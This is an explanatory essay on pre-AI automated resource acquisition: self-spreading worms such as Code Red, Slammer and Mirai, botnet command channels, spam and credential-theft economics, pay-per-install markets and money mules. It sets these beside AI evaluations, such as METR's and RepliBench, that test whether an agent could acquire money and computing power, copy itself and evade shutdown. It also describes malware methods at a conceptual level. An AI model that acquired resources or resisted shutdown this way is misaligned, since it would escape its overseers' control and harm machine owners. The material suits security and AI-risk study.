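# Botnets, cryptojacking and ransomware: automated resource acquisition before generative AI

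## What does it mean for software to acquire resources automatically?

Automated resource acquisition, in computer crime, means taking computing power, data or money from other people's machines with programs that need little or no human work for each victim. Self-spreading programs first drew wide notice in 1988. From the 2000s on, criminals built businesses on these programs and their descendants by renting out captured computers, sending spam through them, mining cryptocurrency on them and locking up their owners' files for ransom. All of this began before generative AI, which writes text and code on request. This history is relevant to AI because researchers now test whether AI systems could acquire money and computing power without human help, and the older programs are the obvious comparison.

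A *worm* is a program that copies itself to other machines over a network without a person acting on each one. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) contrast it with a virus, which is carried in a file and generally needs a user to do something before it can spread. They concede the boundary is blurry. Melissa, one of the best-known email worms, also needed someone to open an attachment.

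A *botnet* is a set of compromised machines controlled by one operator or group. The word combines "robot" and "network", according to NIST's *Botnet*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary. Commands travel over a channel called *command and control*, and CISA's *Explore Terms*, the US cybersecurity agency's glossary, calls the person who sends them a "bot master". A worm can infect many machines without creating a botnet if it has no channel for commands. An operator can also build a botnet without a worm, by using malicious emails and web pages.

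*Cryptojacking* is using other people's computers without their consent to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing the calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins. *Ransomware* is malware (malicious software) that encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The criminals often also threaten to sell or leak data they have copied, according to CISA's *Resources* page on ransomware. An *AI agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it acts, reads the result and acts again.

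### What there is to take

The most obvious resource is computing power, taken from a processor that someone else bought and pays to run. Bandwidth, the rate at which a machine can send data, lets an attacker flood a website until it goes down, then ask the owner for money to stop. Network addresses are a less obvious resource. Spam filters block addresses with a record of sending spam, so spammers want a steady supply of clean ones, such as those of ordinary household computers. Weaver and colleagues describe how the worm Sobig came with a companion program that turned infected machines into mail relays for spammers. Software can also acquire money and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and card numbers that let one person pass as another.

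Criminals still have to turn everything on that list except money into money. This step, called *cash-out*, converts stolen data, access or cryptocurrency into funds they can spend, and it can be harder than the theft. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research gives the example of bank passwords in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Banks can reverse most transfers once somebody notices the fraud, so the thief needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule is usable for only one or two transfers, and mules are scarcer than stolen passwords.

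A worm can also spread without acquiring anything its author can use. The part of a worm that does something other than spread is its payload, and Weaver and colleagues reported in 2003 that by far the most common case was a payload that was missing or did not work. Such a worm can still clog networks across the world.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

In 2010, close to two billion people used the Internet. Many neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. Herley's paper from that year, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attributes this to the cost of attacks.

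A *scalable attack* is one whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked. Once a phishing gang has its servers and its fake bank page, sending ten million emails costs barely more than sending five million. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley telling his audience, "In that case, you attack everyone as often as possible." A *targeted attack* takes work on each person, such as reading up on an executive and then writing to her in the manner of a colleague. Herley's later article tests for scalability by doubling the number of people attacked, which raises the cost of a scalable attack very little but doubles the cost of a targeted one. Worms, spam and mass phishing pass this test. Most types of attack fail it because someone must do at least one step by hand for each victim.

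A simple formula captures the idea:

C(N) = F + cN

Here N is the number of people attacked, whether or not the attack succeeds, F is the fixed cost of getting started, and c is the cost of attacking each additional person. Doubling N barely raises the total cost when F is much larger than cN, but roughly doubles it when cN is much larger than F.

To illustrate with invented numbers how much the two cases differ, suppose a mass attacker spends $20,000 on software and servers plus a tenth of a cent per person, while a targeted attacker spends $500 on setup plus $400 of skilled time per person.

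| People attacked | Mass attack: total | Mass attack: per person | Targeted attack: total | Targeted attack: per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $4,500 | $450 |
| 1,000 | $20,001 | $20 | $400,500 | $400.50 |
| 1,000,000 | $21,000 | 2.1 cents | $400,000,500 | $400 |

*Invented figures, rounded.*

The targeted attack costs less for up to 48 people and more beyond that. The mass attack costs hardly more for a million people than for ten, but the targeted attack would cost $400 million, so nobody does it at that scale.

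Profit also depends on the reward, which Herley writes as R(N) = N × Y × V, where Y is the yield (the share of attacks that succeed) and V is the average amount taken per success. In the invented example, the mass attacker who reaches a million people breaks even if one in 10,000 loses $210. The targeted attacker still needs more than $1,600 from each success even if one attack in four succeeds, which would be a very high rate.

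Herley's illustration uses a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the spammer just broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For the same money, someone who spends an hour on each victim at the minimum wage reaches 386 people, so the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. Personalising the emails raises the success rate by far less than that. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails worked on 16% of recipients and personalised ones on 72%, four and a half times as many.

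Mass attackers also drive down the price of what they steal, because they all reach the same people and together produce more stolen passwords and captured machines than anyone can use. A mass attacker can respond by sending more attacks, but a targeted attacker who pursues the same ordinary victims still spends the same on each one and earns less.

So the targeted attacker needs a higher V to make up the difference, and on Herley's account that requires value to be both concentrated and visible. Value is concentrated when a few people are worth far more than everyone else. Wealth is distributed this way, and by the figure he used, only 1.8% of Americans have more than the average. Value is visible when the attacker can tell who those people are before spending the $400. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, gives an example of what happens when these conditions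 aren't met. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

Visibility is probably the harder of the two to find. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, he needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the people worth attacking as among the rest, according to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. The article gives the same ratio for mammograms as about 14.5, after decades of medical effort. Most people escape targeted attacks because nobody can profitably pick them out. Companies are easier to pick out than rich individuals, and ransomware groups such as Conti later hired staff to target companies.

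In the formula, c may be tiny but is never zero. If it were, Herley argues, criminals would attack every target continuously, and there would be far more spam than there is. A scheme can also be scalable at one stage and not at the next, so a crime described as automated may be only partly automated. The "Nigerian prince" fraud begins as bulk email, but once somebody replies, the fraudster has to manipulate that person patiently by hand.

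Technology can also change the cost per person, and it has made one kind of targeted attack much cheaper. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested five language models at writing scam emails tailored to individuals from their public social media data, and put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. That is less than a thousandth of the cost of Herley's hour at the minimum wage, but still at least a hundred times too much for the 2010 spammer. Herley calculated that a spammer with returns like those in his example could spend at most $0.00002 extra per message on personalisation, even if it multiplied the yield by four and a half. A criminal seeking larger sums could afford more. The 2026 figure covers only generating the email, not dealing with replies.

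### Four questions inside the word "autonomous"

A low cost per victim means that an attack needs little human work for each person. It does not settle whether the program is autonomous, a word that writers use in different senses. Weaver and colleagues call Code Red and Slammer, two worms of the early 2000s, "fully autonomous", meaning that they start running on a new machine without waiting for a user or a timer. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities a language-model agent would need to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to novel challenges. Code Red did not adapt. If a machine lacked the flaw it exploited, the worm went on to the next address.

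Part of the confusion goes away if one asks who chooses the goal, who changes the method when it fails, who maintains the system and who receives the proceeds.

People chose the goal of every worm. Weaver and colleagues list motives including curiosity, pride, extortion and political protest. They note that "worms are ultimately written by humans" and suggest that removing the motive is sometimes the easiest defence.

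People also had to make any changes to the method. A typical worm can break in through only one or a few security holes, and once owners have closed them, it can't spread further until a programmer gives it a way through another. The Slapper worm, for example, was made by an attacker who took the source code of an older worm, Scalper, and inserted a new exploit, the piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw.

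The division of labour between people and software is less clear for maintenance. The Hybris worm fetched its own updates by checking public newsgroups for new modules, which it verified cryptographically before running, but somebody still had to write them. Spammers and the people who paid them benefited from Sobig's relays, while the worm itself did not hold or spend any money.

Different answers to these questions give three grades of acquisition.

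*Automated acquisition* is taking resources by a procedure fixed in advance, without a person acting against each victim. A vending machine is a legitimate counterpart. It takes coins from anyone at any hour, but if the slot jams, it takes none until a technician repairs it.

*Autonomous acquisition* means taking resources while choosing and revising the method without a human. It resembles the work of a door-to-door salesman whose firm has told him only to bring in orders. He switches to evenings when nobody answers in the mornings, and drops a pitch that doesn't work. He doesn't consult the office about these changes, though it still pays for his car and collects the money. A program acting autonomously would make similar changes without an operator telling it how.

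Acquisition is *self-sustaining* when its proceeds keep the acquiring program running without a human having to maintain it. Similarly, a dandelion in a lawn uses what it draws from soil and sunlight to grow more roots and seeds, without anyone tending it.

The dandelion is a deliberate example of something that does not choose its methods. A program could in principle sustain itself by a fixed procedure, or revise its methods while a human pays all its bills, so the grades do not form a single scale. None of them requires the program to choose its own goal. Worms are hard to classify. Each machine a worm infects supplies the processor and electricity for the next round of copying, so in a sense the worm sustains itself on what it acquires, but only as long as the flaw it exploits stays open.

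Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a similar distinction in RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself and survive without human help. They treat obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power, and persisting on hardware for long periods as separate abilities.

The claim to be tested is that autonomous resource acquisition is decades old. Programs have long taken computing power and money from strangers without a human operating them, so on this view an AI agent that did the same would be doing nothing new.

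## How did worms and bots take over machines with nobody at the keyboard?

The first programs called worms did useful work on machines whose users had agreed to it. Shoch and Hupp wrote them at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center for the center's Alto computers. More than 100 of these computers shared a local network, and they often sat idle at night. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) write that they came to see the building as one computer with 100 processors and no program to run. The idea recalled the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, a program that nobody can remove from a network.

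A Xerox worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. To grow, a segment sent a short query to each address on the network in ascending order. If a machine replied that it was idle, the segment requested a restart over the network and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load. It could not force the restart, because the machines, Xerox Altos, gave outsiders no way to take control of a running program. The segments sent each other regular status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others found a replacement. These worms displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, made wake-up calls by telephone, computed frames of animation and tested network connections on as many as 120 machines.

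One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm loaded itself again and the machine crashed again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that it could still spread but could no longer run. The building was large, some rooms were locked, and they couldn't tell which machines still had active copies. They had worried that a worm might get out of control, so they had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that told every copy to halt. The packet stopped the worm, but 100 machines around the building were left crashed.

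Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past a set limit. They report that after the test period their worms ran without fault, one of them for more than a month. Moore, Shannon and Brown write in *Code-Red* that researchers still gave up on worms as tools because a malfunction could do so much harm.

### The Morris worm

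At 18:00 on 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released a 99-line worm onto the Internet. He used a computer at MIT to disguise its origin, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Morris*, a summary of the court case that followed. According to the facts reproduced in *Case United States v. Morris* (2010), his goal was to demonstrate how inadequate network security was by exploiting defects he had discovered. He wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention.

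People noticed the worm within hours. At 00:34 that night, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning that there might be a virus loose on the Internet. *A Tour of the Worm*, an analysis based on a decompiled copy of the program, puts the number of infected computers in the "hundreds or thousands" and reports that the load made many of them unusable. The worm got in by exploiting holes in a mail program and in a service for looking up users, using commands for running programs on other machines, and guessing passwords.

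Unlike an idle Alto, the machines that Morris's worm entered could not refuse it. The worm took nothing that Morris could sell, but like the Xerox program, it spread further than intended and stopped computers it was not meant to stop.

### From one machine to the next

Most worms repeat a short cycle. The worm picks an address and tries to break into the machine there through a weakness its author chose before release. If that works, it copies itself onto the machine, and the copy starts the same cycle. If it fails, the worm moves on to the next address.

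Many worms pick addresses at random. Nearly every attempt fails, because the Internet's main addressing system has room for about 4.3 billion addresses and a given flaw might be exploitable at only a few hundred thousand of them. But a failed attempt takes only a fraction of a second on a computer that somebody else owns, so the worm's author spends almost nothing on each additional victim.

The Code Red worm of July 2001 shows how much a worm's speed depends on its random numbers. It got in through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server. The first version spread slowly because it started its random-number generator from the same value on every machine. Each new copy therefore worked through the same lists of addresses as earlier copies and mostly reached machines that were already infected or immune. On 19 July a second version appeared that corrected this mistake and changed little else.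 It infected 359,104 computers in less than 14 hours, peaking at more than 2,000 a minute. Moore and colleagues measured this from the probes that reached a large block of monitored addresses.

Someone had to start Code Red. The first three machines that researchers saw sending out the original version's probes were not on any list of addresses the worm could generate. The researchers believe that whoever was behind the worm had broken into those three machines and planted it there.

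### The spread equation

About eight hours after the second version of Code Red stopped spreading, Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, a post to a security mailing list, offered a model of the outbreak that he described as "late night, hasty math". It held up well enough that Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, built their analysis on it:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

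Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines infected at time *t*, between 0 and 1, and da/dt is the speed at which that share grows. *K* is the initial compromise rate, the number of other machines that one infected machine finds and infects per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. The last term, 1 − a, is the share still uninfected, and it is included because reaching an already infected machine adds no new infection.

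The equation has an exact solution:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

*T* is the time at which half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Plotted over time, the solution is the same S-shaped curve that describes simple epidemics. While *a* is tiny, 1 − *a* is close to 1 and the worm grows exponentially, but the number of infected machines stays small for a while. Growth is fastest at *T*, because many copies are searching and many vulnerable machines are still uninfected. After that, more and more attempts reach machines that are already infected, and the curve flattens out.

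*K* depends on the number of vulnerable machines, even though that number does not appear in the equation. For a worm that picks addresses at random, *K* is the number of attempts it makes per hour multiplied by the share of all addresses that are vulnerable. The worm therefore spreads faster if it searches faster or if the flawed software is more common. Patching half of the vulnerable machines halves *K*.

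Staniford and colleagues found that a *K* of 1.8 per hour fitted the data from Code Red's outbreak on 19 July. The worm had nearly run out of new machines to infect by midnight UTC, when its code made it stop spreading. It revived on 1 August because some infected machines with wrong clocks had kept spreading it. This time *K* was about 0.7, so they inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the meantime.

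That inference is probably too generous to the owners. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected addresses every day and found that only 32% of the machines had the patch before the August outbreak. They also counted about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, roughly three-quarters of the July figure. The model also simplifies by assuming that all infected machines search equally fast, that the number of vulnerable machines stays fixed and that nobody cleans up an infected one.

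Although the worm attacked web servers, Moore and colleagues suspect that many of the infected machines were office desktops whose users had no idea that they were running a web server. The number of active infections rose sharply at around eight in the morning local time and fell in the afternoon and evening, as people switched off their computers and went home. Machines on home and small-business connections made up 21% of those infected, and recognisable web servers only 0.5%, although more than half of the infected machines had no registered name by which to classify them.

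### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software and was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. It fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Early on, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second. A copy of Code Red managed only about 11 attempts a second, because it had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply.

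Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and that the number infected doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. At that rate, a worm starting from one machine would reach 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes.

This is the ideal case, in which the worm wastes no attempts on machines it has already infected. The spread equation includes those wasted attempts, and it predicts that the worm will have infected only half of the machines after 2.3 minutes.

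| Time after release | Machines infected | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 | 0.02% |
| 1 minute | 130 | 0.2% |
| 1 minute 30 seconds | 1,500 | 2% |
| 2 minutes | 14,400 | 19% |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 54,900 | 73% |
| 3 minutes | 72,700 | 97% |

*Calculated from the equation for 75,000 vulnerable machines, one machine infected at the start and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Rounded.*

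After one minute, the worm has infected about 130 machines worldwide. In the half minute after the two-minute mark, it infects 40,000 more, far more than in the first two minutes. In the last half minute it adds fewer than 18,000, because most of the vulnerable machines it reaches are already infected.

Slammer followed this sort of curve at first and then fell behind it, because its own traffic lowered *K*, which the equation treats as a constant. The equation gives 90% infection in under three minutes, but measurements show only that the worm passed 90% within ten minutes. After about three minutes, infected machines were together trying more than 55 million addresses a second, and much of the network had no bandwidth left to carry more. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team's journal article, explains that each new copy had to compete with existing ones for the same crowded links,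 and that some networks failed altogether under the load.

The 8.5-second doubling time appears to be the time that one infected machine took to find one victim. Moore and colleagues equate it with a *K* of about 7 infections a minute, and 60 divided by 7 is about 8.6. In the equation, the infected population doubles every ln 2/*K*, which is shorter because new copies join the search at once. That gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds and cuts the 16 doublings to about 1.6 minutes. Their 37-minute doubling time for Code Red also looks like the time one machine took to find one victim, and the equation would give a doubling time of about 26 minutes.

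On either figure, no administrator could have reacted in time. Many sites began to block Slammer's packets within an hour, but by then the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread. Slammer carried no payload, yet its traffic alone knocked out part of Bank of America's cash-machine network and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle.

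Nobody has claimed to have written the worm. According to Moore and colleagues, the author was a decent but unremarkable programmer who borrowed much of the code from a published exploit and made three small mistakes in the random-number generator. As a result, each copy could reach only part of the Internet's addresses, however long it ran. The worm still got nearly everywhere because its copies started at different points and covered different parts.

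### Mirai

Code Red and Slammer ran on ordinary computers and needed no further commands once released. Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, spread in a similar way, but it was a botnet, so its operators could send commands to the infected machines. It ran mainly on security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

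The original version of Mirai logged in to devices using standard passwords that manufacturers had set and many owners had never changed, so it didn't need a software flaw. Its source code, which appeared on a hackers' forum at the end of September 2016, contained a list of 62 username and password pairs. The list had only 46 different passwords, including "123456" and "password".

An infected device searched random addresses for other devices that offered a remote login, then tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from a list. If only one pair on the list worked, the ten tries had roughly a one-in-six chance of including it. That was enough for a program with hundreds of thousands of copies, because another copy would try the same device later.

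When a login worked, the infected device sent the new device's address and password to a server. A separate program called a loader then logged in and installed the version of Mirai that suited the new device's processor. This all happened automatically, but Mirai relied on servers that somebody had to set up and keep online, whereas Code Red and Slammer needed nothing more from their authors after release.

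Mirai began with a two-hour scan from a single address at a hosting company. Some 40 minutes after the scan ended, the botnet emerged:

- 834 devices were searching for others within the first minute.
- It had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours.
- The population then held at 200,000 to 300,000 for much of September.
- It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and was down to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

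Antonakakis and colleagues give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, about half the speed of Code Red. But no single doubling time fits these counts well, because the botnet grew about thirteenfold in nine minutes and then only sixfold over the rest of the 20 hours. Their possible explanations for the modest pace include weak devices on slow connections, unreliable password guessing and a bottleneck at the loader. Most infected devices sent probes at less than 250 bytes a second, whereas Slammer had sent around 6,000 times as much per machine.

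The evidence on device types is less complete than the evidence on numbers. Mirai shut down some of the services that researchers normally use to identify a device, and Antonakakis and colleagues could identify only about a third of the responses they collected. Most of the identified responses came from cameras, recorders and routers. The evidence on where the infected devices were is clearer. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of them at the time of Mirai's first famous attack, whereas the United States had more than 40% of the machines infected by Code Red and by Slammer.

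### A fixed repertoire

Each of these programs used only the methods built into it before release. Slammer exploited a single flaw, which Microsoft had patched six months earlier. A fix for the flaw Code Red exploited had been available for 23 days when the fast version appeared. To remove the original Mirai and keep it out, an owner only had to change the device's default password to one that wasn't on Mirai's list and then restart the device.

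A worm can carry more than one method of infecting machines. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, is thought to have used at least five, including email attachments, infected web pages and back doors left by another worm, Code Red II. This made Nimda harder to keep out, since an owner who closed one route could still leave the others open, and it persisted for months. But its methods were a fixed set chosen in advance, as were those of later worms such as Conficker and WannaCry. A worm driven by an AI model is of interest largely because it might not be limited to such a set.

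Patches took effect slowly because millions of owners had to install them. A fixed method of attack can therefore keep working for months on machines whose owners don't install the patch. In the last week of July 2001, with Code Red in the news and a second outbreak expected, the share of surveyed machines with the patch rose by an average of 1.5% a day. It reached 64% only after the worm had come back. Moore and colleagues found machines that caught Code Red while their owners were installing the patch, because so many infected computers were searching for targets at once.

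Only people changed a worm's method, as when someone revised how Code Red generated random numbers. Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that attackers could keep a worm dangerous for much longer by sending it new code after release.

Mirai changed many times in a few months. Once the source code was public, rival operators produced dozens of variants. Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 login lists among the samples they collected, with 371 distinct passwords between them. In late November 2016, one variant added an exploit for a flaw in the remote-management system of certain home routers, and the botnet grew rapidly to its peak of 600,000 infected devices. Many Deutsche Telekom customers lost their connections. The company patched its routers soon afterwards, and the number of infected devices fell again.

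## How did botnets turn captured machines into money?

The operator of a botnet can use infected machines to send spam one week and steal passwords the next, which the creator of Code Red could not do. To give the machines new instructions, the operator needs a channel that keeps working when somebody tries to shut it down.

### Three ways to give orders

The simplest channel is a central server. Each infected machine has the server's address built in, connects to it and collects its orders. The operator can redirect the whole botnet quickly and see which machines are online. But if the police seize the server or the hosting company disconnects it, the machines stay infected and receive no new orders. Many early botnets used chat servers, and a researcher who joined the chat channel could see a list of the other infected machines. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues,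 2009) reports that operators then switched to stripped-down servers that hid the list. At that time most botnets still had a central server.

Storm, a large spam botnet of the same period, used peer-to-peer control, in which infected machines find one another and pass messages along. A newly infected machine started with a short list of others and requested more addresses from them. It became a proxy if outside computers could connect to it and a worker if not. Workers requested tasks from proxies, which fetched them from a handful of master servers that the operator probably ran directly. Losing a proxy did the operator little harm, because its workers switched to another one and the master servers stayed hidden. But the orders travelled through machines the operator knew nothing about, so anyone who deliberately infected their own computer could become a proxy and read or change the orders.

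Torpig, a botnet built to steal financial data, used a changing list of domain names. Every infected machine calculated the same list from the date and tried the names in order until a server gave a valid response. If a registrar suspended one name, the operator registered the next for $5 to $10 a year and regained control of the botnet. But anyone who worked out the calculation could also predict the next month's names and register them first.

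The operators of the Conficker worm responded by generating more domain names. Its later versions produced 50,000 a day, of which the operators needed to register only one. Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that registering all of them would cost defenders between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year. Conficker also checked that its orders were authentic, so a defender who owned one of the domains still could not command the infected machines.

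### Spam: 28 sales from 350 million emails

Before 2008, nobody outside the spam business had good figures for what it earned. Joshua Corman, a researcher at IBM, was widely quoted as saying that Storm's spam alone made "millions and millions of dollars every day".

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, tested this by exploiting Storm's peer-to-peer design. They infected eight machines of their own, which became proxies, and altered some of the orders that these relayed to Storm's workers. The workers sent the same spam to the same people, but the links in it now led to copies of the spammers' websites that the researchers had built. One copy imitated an online pharmacy. It recorded who tried to buy something, but it collected no payment details. Another imitated the page from which Storm spread, and offered a harmless program in place of the malware.

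In 26 days the workers tried to send almost 350 million pharmacy emails. Roughly 10,500 addresses that appeared to belong to real people visited the site, about one for every 33,000 emails. Of these, 28 went on to the purchase page, all but one for a "male-enhancement" product. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88, less than $8 per million emails. Herley uses this campaign to illustrate scalable attacks.

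Kanich and colleagues counted attempts to buy, and some of those payments might have failed. With only 28 attempts, chance alone could have moved the total by a third in either direction. The researchers "caution strongly" against applying their rates to other campaigns.

The researchers also extrapolated to the rest of Storm, though they admitted this was speculative. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the pharmacy campaign's revenue at about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. Over a full year, that would be around $3.5 million. The pharmacy business probably kept about half, leaving the spammers with about $1.75 million. This is a good income for a small group, but even $1 million a day would be about 200 times as much.

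Whether the campaign was profitable depends on what it cost to send the emails. Spam services reportedly charged a little under $80 per million emails, and at that price the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to bring in $2,732. After the pharmacy took its share, the spammer would have broken even only if the price were 20 times lower. Kanich and colleagues think Storm's operators were advertising for themselves and paid nobody for delivery, because the pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread Storm, which only the operators had reason to send. If so, the main expense was writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guess took two or three good programmers.

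In the cost formula C(N) = F + cN, the cost of the programmers is F, and c had to be below $0.000004 per email for the campaign to make money. That was too little to pay for human work on each email. One second of work per email at $7.25 an hour would have cost $700,000 in wages.

Storm recruited new machines the same way. In the two campaigns that spread the malware, 541 people ran the harmless program that the researchers had substituted for it, about one for every 226,000 emails. At the retail price for spam, each infection would have cost about $18, but Storm's operators paid almost nothing. The researchers estimate that Storm gained between 3,500 and 8,500 machines a day.

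Spam botnets needed a steady supply of machines whose addresses were not blacklisted. Of the 40,864 infected machines that reported back on deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist at some point. Most of these were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders. Half of those added later were listed within an hour and a half.

### Torpig's ten days

Torpig's operators made money from data that people typed and stored on their computers. The malware collected passwords from browsers and email programs, and when somebody visited their bank's website, it could insert a convincing form to collect their card number. Infected machines uploaded the stolen data every 20 minutes.

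The operators had not registered all of their future domain names. Stone-Gross and colleagues worked out how the names were calculated, bought the ones the machines would use in the three weeks from 25 January 2009, and waited for the machines to connect. They acknowledged each upload but sent no instructions, in case a change broke something important such as a hospital computer. On 4 February the operators distributed a new version of Torpig that calculated the names differently, which ended the experiment after ten days.

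During those days, 182,800 machines connected from more than 1.2 million network addresses. Many internet providers change a home connection's address from time to time, and one machine used 694 addresses in ten days. Counting addresses would have made the botnet look almost seven times its true size, which is a reason to be wary of botnet sizes reported in the press. On average, only about 49,000 machines were online at a time.

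The machines sent in logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, as well as 1,660 credit and debit card numbers. Thirty of the card numbers came from one victim, who worked from home for a call centre and had been typing in customers' orders.

Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated the value of the stolen bank accounts and cards using price ranges from the security company Symantec, which were $10 to $1,000 for an account and 10 cents to $25 for a card. The total is between $83,000 and $8.3 million. Nearly all of that range comes from the price of a bank account, since the cards would add at most about $41,500. No one saw these accounts sold. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, point out that such price lists record what anonymous sellers asked for, and that no published study they knew of had observed a single sale on these markets.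 The lower figure is therefore more credible, though even that assumes there was a buyer for every account.

Torpig's operators may have sold the data rather than using it themselves. Each copy of the program carried one of 12 labels and attached it to everything it sent, but copies with different labels otherwise behaved identically. Stone-Gross and colleagues believe the labels stood for paying customers, each of whom received the data from their own share of the machines.

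### Infections by the thousand

By 2010 a criminal who wanted a botnet could buy infected machines. *Pay-per-install* services put a customer's program on as many computers as the customer paid for, in whichever countries the customer chose. Many of these services paid affiliates to do the infecting. The affiliates installed a small program called a downloader, which then fetched the customers' malware. An affiliate might hide the downloader in pirated software, or install it on the machines of a botnet they already had for extra income.

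For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011) wrote programs that imitated the downloaders of four pay-per-install services. From August 2010 to February 2011, the programs requested the files these services were distributing, using connections in 15 countries. They collected more than a million files, of which only 9,153 were distinct. The files included 12 of the 20 most common malware families of the time, so a large part of the malware business was evidently paying others to infect machines.

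A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, usually the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest, mostly in Asia. Caballero and colleagues took these prices from earlier reports rather than measuring them. Buyers may have paid more for American computers because they expected to steal more from them than from Asian ones, though the number of machines on offer also affects the price.

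The services often sold the same machine more than once by installing several customers' programs on it. Each additional program made the owner more likely to notice a problem and clean the machine, which hurt the customers who had paid earlier. Some affiliates also seem to have bought installations from the same service they sold to, apparently to profit from the difference in price.

A legal or half-legal pay-per-install trade developed alongside the criminal one. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, a later study of four commercial networks, found that developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation of unwanted software, such as programs that insert advertisements into web pages. It estimates that these networks accounted for more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware.

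The studies give a rough idea of what one machine was worth:

| Source of income | Per machine | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam | 9 cents | Attempted purchases, divided by the 31,348 workers that took orders through the researchers' proxies |
| Torpig's stolen accounts and cards | 45 cents to $45 | Ten days of data at sellers' asking prices |
| One installation, US or Britain | 10 to 18 cents | Reported price to the customer |
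| One installation, cheapest countries | 0.7 to 0.8 cents | Reported price to the customer |

*Calculated from the figures of Kanich, Stone-Gross, Caballero and their colleagues.*

The rows are not strictly comparable. A Storm worker stayed connected to the researchers' proxies for only 40 minutes on average, so it must have earned more than 9 cents over its lifetime. But apart from the upper end of the Torpig estimate, the amounts are so small that human labour on each machine would use them up. One minute of work at $7.25 an hour costs 12 cents. An operator who spent a minute on each machine would have lost money on the spam in the table, and that minute would have cost 15 times as much as a cheap installation.

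### The scarce money mule

Buying infections also made stolen passwords cheap. Torpig obtained one bank login for every 22 machines, so at $100 to $180 per thousand installations, a criminal with similar software could expect to pay $2 to $4 per login. Sellers on underground markets typically asked for 5% or less of the money in the account, which suggests that they could not easily withdraw it themselves.

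Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that a thief with a stolen bank password usually couldn't turn it into money. An American rule, Regulation E, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it within two days, and most banks refund everything. If anyone with a password could move money out of an account in a way that nobody could trace or reverse, customers could rob their own banks by sending their savings to a secret account, claiming fraud and collecting the refund. Banks that promise refunds could not survive this, so they must have made sure that transfers needing only a password can be reversed. For payments that cannot be reversed, such as a Western Union transfer, they want the customer to appear in person with identification and a signature.

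A thief with a stolen password therefore needs a money mule. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief moves $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule, who is left $8,100 in debt, the same amount the thief gained. On this view, the thief used the stolen password mainly to make the mule believe that the money was there.

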